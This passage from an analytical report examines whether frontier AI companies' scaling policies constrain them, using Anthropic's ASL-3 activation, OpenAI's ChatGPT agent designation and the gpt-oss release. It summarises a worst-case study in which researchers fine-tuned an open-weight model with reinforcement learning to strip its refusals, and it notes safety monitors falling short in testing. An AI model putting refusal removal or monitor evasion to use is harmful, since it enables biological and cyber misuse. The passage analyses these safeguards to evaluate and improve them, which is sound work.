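Weaker wording in a commitment does not prove that a company changed it to launch a particular model, but outsiders find that motive hard to rule out. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), this is because developers define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. Their record also gives some grounds for suspicion, since a study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on securing model weights.

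### When the rule makes a difference

The basic rule in these policies is simple to write down. Let C be a model's capability, T the threshold, S the strength of the safeguards and R the strength that the policy requires. The company may release the model if

C < T or S ≥ R.

Capabilities and safeguards do not lie on single scales, so the symbols stand for judgements. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the policies commonly require a test of capabilities before the company adds safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. These two assessments correspond to the two conditions. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the company must be able to show that C is below T.

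The rule holds a company back only when its model has reached the capability threshold and its safeguards fall short of the required standard. Otherwise, the company can launch whether or not it follows the rule. Outsiders seldom learn whether a model reached the threshold before its safeguards were ready, because companies usually announce the model, its designation and the finished safeguards together.

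A release with safeguards therefore has at least three possible explanations:

1. The safeguards met a requirement that the company had set in advance.
2. The company lowered the requirement to fit the safeguards it had.
3. The company did not declare that a model had reached the threshold until its safeguards were ready.

The release of Claude Opus 4 has elements of the first two. Testing showed that Anthropic's classifiers made jailbreaks much harder to find, but the company had also narrowed its security standard eight days before the release and chosen its own reading of the deployment standard. According to Karnofsky, some people thought ASL-3 security was supposed to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. He also thinks Anthropic probably meets the lower standard even without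 its limits on outgoing data, which would mean it did more than that standard required.

ChatGPT agent fits the third explanation better. OpenAI had already put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, which it classed as below High. The next month, it treated ChatGPT agent as High, although the two models performed similarly on most tests. Companies have a motive to time their classifications this way. According to GovAI, Anthropic has acknowledged that its old policy created such a motive.

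A company that has safeguards ready when it declares a crossing may have prepared early, or it may have declared the crossing only because the safeguards were ready. The published evidence on ChatGPT agent doesn't show whether OpenAI would have made the same declaration without them.

### How much a release or a delay reveals

A release with safeguards is weak evidence either way about whether a policy constrained the developer. In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the policy "binds", meaning that the company would hold back a model whose safeguards fell short.

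| What the company does (invented probabilities) | If the policy binds | If it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases on schedule with safeguards | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Accepts a costly delay to finish safeguards | 0.18 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Releases without the required safeguards | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The observer updates by multiplying the odds that the policy binds by this ratio. After one release on schedule, even odds become 0.89 to 1, so the probability that the policy binds falls from 50% to 47%. A costly delay would instead raise it to 86%.

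A release on schedule is likely whether or not the policy binds the company. A binding policy gives the company a strong reason to finish its safeguards in time, but even without one it may add safeguards to protect its reputation or prevent misuse. Even five such releases would lower the probability that the policy is binding to only about 36%, assuming the releases are independent. Releases by the same few companies are not independent, so the real change should be smaller.

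How strongly a delay suggests that a company's policy binds depends on the cause of the delay. Suppose companies whose policies do not bind also delay 12% of the time, because of security incidents or unfinished products. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 1.5, and a delay raises the probability that the policy binds only to 60%. OpenAI attributed part of its slowdown in the summer of 2026 to the Hugging Face attack, which makes the slowdown weaker evidence that its policy binds.

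### What Anthropic's policy changed

A more direct test is whether a company's policy led it to do something it would not otherwise have done. After Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to build the ASL-3 protections early, which is the kind of preparation we would expect if Hubinger's argument is right.

Anthropic might have prepared even without the policy. The best evidence on this question comes from Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy. He believes the company's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP". Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy.

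The policy also helped coordinate people who had other priorities. One team had to build the classifiers into the systems that served customers. Others handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure partner companies ran the same protections. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of these teams. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared requirement, only some teams would have treated the work as important, and protection would have been weak.

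Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind the policy, so he has reasons to credit it. But he is unsure that the jailbreak work was worth all the effort. He thinks the policy increased Anthropic's security capacity but may have drawn attention away from ordinary improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. These doubts make his testimony more credible. They also show that a policy can change a company's behavior without directing its effort where it would most reduce risk.

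The policy did much less to prepare Anthropic for the next level. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting deployment severely enough to have a similar effect. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much on its own.

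The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Anthropic replaced the policy instead of taking either of the options Karnofsky describes, which were to try desperate projects that would probably waste resources, or to improve security gradually and hope that the requirements did not apply soon.

Anthropic's policy therefore seems to have constrained the company where compliance was difficult but manageable. ASL-3 required new classifiers, staff and some inconvenience to customers, all of which Anthropic accepted. ASL-4 might have required it to fall behind its competitors. Hubinger's argument holds up well for ASL-3, but the ASL-4 case suggests that a voluntary policy is least reliable when a pause would hurt the developer most, which is the problem he had hoped regulation would solve.

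### OpenAI's preparations in June 2025

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) said the company expected its upcoming models to reach High. OpenAI had already used early safeguards on o3 and other models below that level, which helped it improve the technical systems and fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious activity. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach.

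Twenty-nine days before it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also warned that its rule for High models could mean delaying a launch, limiting access or turning off features, "even if it disappoints users".

These preparations are evidence that OpenAI made an effort before a formal requirement applied. They are weaker evidence that the framework caused the effort, because OpenAI also said it acted because it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. A company that believed this might have built similar safeguards without a framework.

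OpenAI also described a higher standard of protection in public than it first achieved. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes a company official saying, "We basically need, like, near perfection", with human reviewers catching harmful uses that the automated systems missed. In testing, ChatGPT agent's monitor fell well short of near perfection. OpenAI had other layers of protection, and a remark in an interview is not a formal requirement. Still, the gap illustrates how much a company can lower its expectations without breaking a written rule.

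### Developers with weaker triggers

Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, although neither company's policy required it to. The companies might therefore have taken some of their other precautions without a policy too.

Comparing risks gives more support to the view that the policies constrained developers. UK AISI found that companies often defended best against biological misuse, where their policies had the most detailed thresholds. But companies may have both written those thresholds and built those protections because they considered biological weapons especially dangerous.

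Anthropic also reports that some other companies have introduced bioweapons classifiers similar to its own. Anthropic's policy did not bind those companies, but it influenced them if they copied its approach. The policies deserve less credit for the classifiers if the companies would have built them anyway.

The makers of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 would be a more useful comparison, because they are not among the twelve companies with published policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But nobody has established that these models reached OpenAI's High threshold, so they are not evidence of what a developer without such a policy does when its model becomes that dangerous. The best test of the two readings would compare equally dangerous models from companies with and without a policy, but no such comparison is available.

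Launch dates provide little evidence of whether the commitments constrained developers. Anthropic's account of activating ASL-3 does not mention a postponed launch, and companies can move an unannounced date without outsiders noticing. The clearest public case of a delay is OpenAI's Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* describes it as possibly the first time a leading company slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns, but the length of the delay is unknown.

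### gpt-oss and releases that cannot be undone

On August 5, 2025, less than three weeks after it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the company cannot add protections or withdraw access after such a release.

This almost eliminates the second half of the rule. If nobody can make S reliably meet R, the company may release the model only if C < T. In practice, the company could not publish a model that crossed the threshold, at least until developers find safeguards that attackers cannot remove by retraining the model. C must also include any capability an attacker could add, so it is higher than the capability of the model as released.

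*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure this. The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with good training systems, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

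First, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology training worked much better than the cyber training. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but scored lower on OpenAI's other biological tests. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

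The cyber version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional hacking challenges and completed none of the simulated network attacks without help. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

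Removing dangerous material from the training data is a safeguard that stays with a model after its weights are published. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, so halving the data had made little difference.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was below High in both areas. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

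This test was more demanding than checking whether the original model refused harmful requests, and OpenAI would have had no other safeguard to rely on if the result had been bad. But the good result does not show whether OpenAI would have withheld the model after a bad one.

The main weakness in OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was below High is the comparison with o3. OpenAI used o3 as an example of a model below High, but it had just treated ChatGPT agent as High partly because earlier models were close to the threshold. The retrained gpt-oss could also search the web, and it performed close to o3 in SecureBio's tests. A precautionary designation was relatively easy for OpenAI to adopt for ChatGPT agent because the safeguards were ready, but it would have stopped the release of gpt-oss. Developers have the strongest incentive to conclude that a model is below the threshold when no safeguards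 are available, which is also when a mistake is hardest to correct.

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the danger from other open models. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out during its assessment and performed competitively on biology. OpenAI had not retrained those models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

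Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of open models could reach High or even Critical with each improving only slightly on the last. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What developers can learn from gradual deployment

Many developers hope to learn how to manage dangerous models by releasing gradually more capable ones and fixing problems as they appear. The biological cases offer some support for this approach. OpenAI tried its protections on o3 before it treated any model as High, and Anthropic's later classifiers cost much less to run than its first ones. Both companies learned from common events such as false alarms, attempted jailbreaks and customer complaints.

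The developers improved their safeguards with experience but learned less about whether the models were dangerous enough to need them. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's evidence on that question was still inconclusive more than nine months after Opus 4's release.

The absence of a known catastrophe is also weak evidence that the safeguards work. The table of first crossings at the beginning has seven entries. If each were an independent release with a 35% chance of leading to a catastrophe, all seven would still pass safely about 5% of the time, since 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, seven safe releases therefore rule out only risks above about 35% per release. Other evidence suggests that the risk was far lower, but seven releases are too few to show it. There may have been no catastrophe because the safeguards stopped an attack, because the models were not capable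 enough to help with one, or because no capable attacker tried.

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. None of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed commits the company to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. METR and UK AISI have published critical results anyway, but the companies control much of what such groups can examine.

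Gradual public release also reveals little about what happens beforehand. According to Axios, the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test, started a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling safely.
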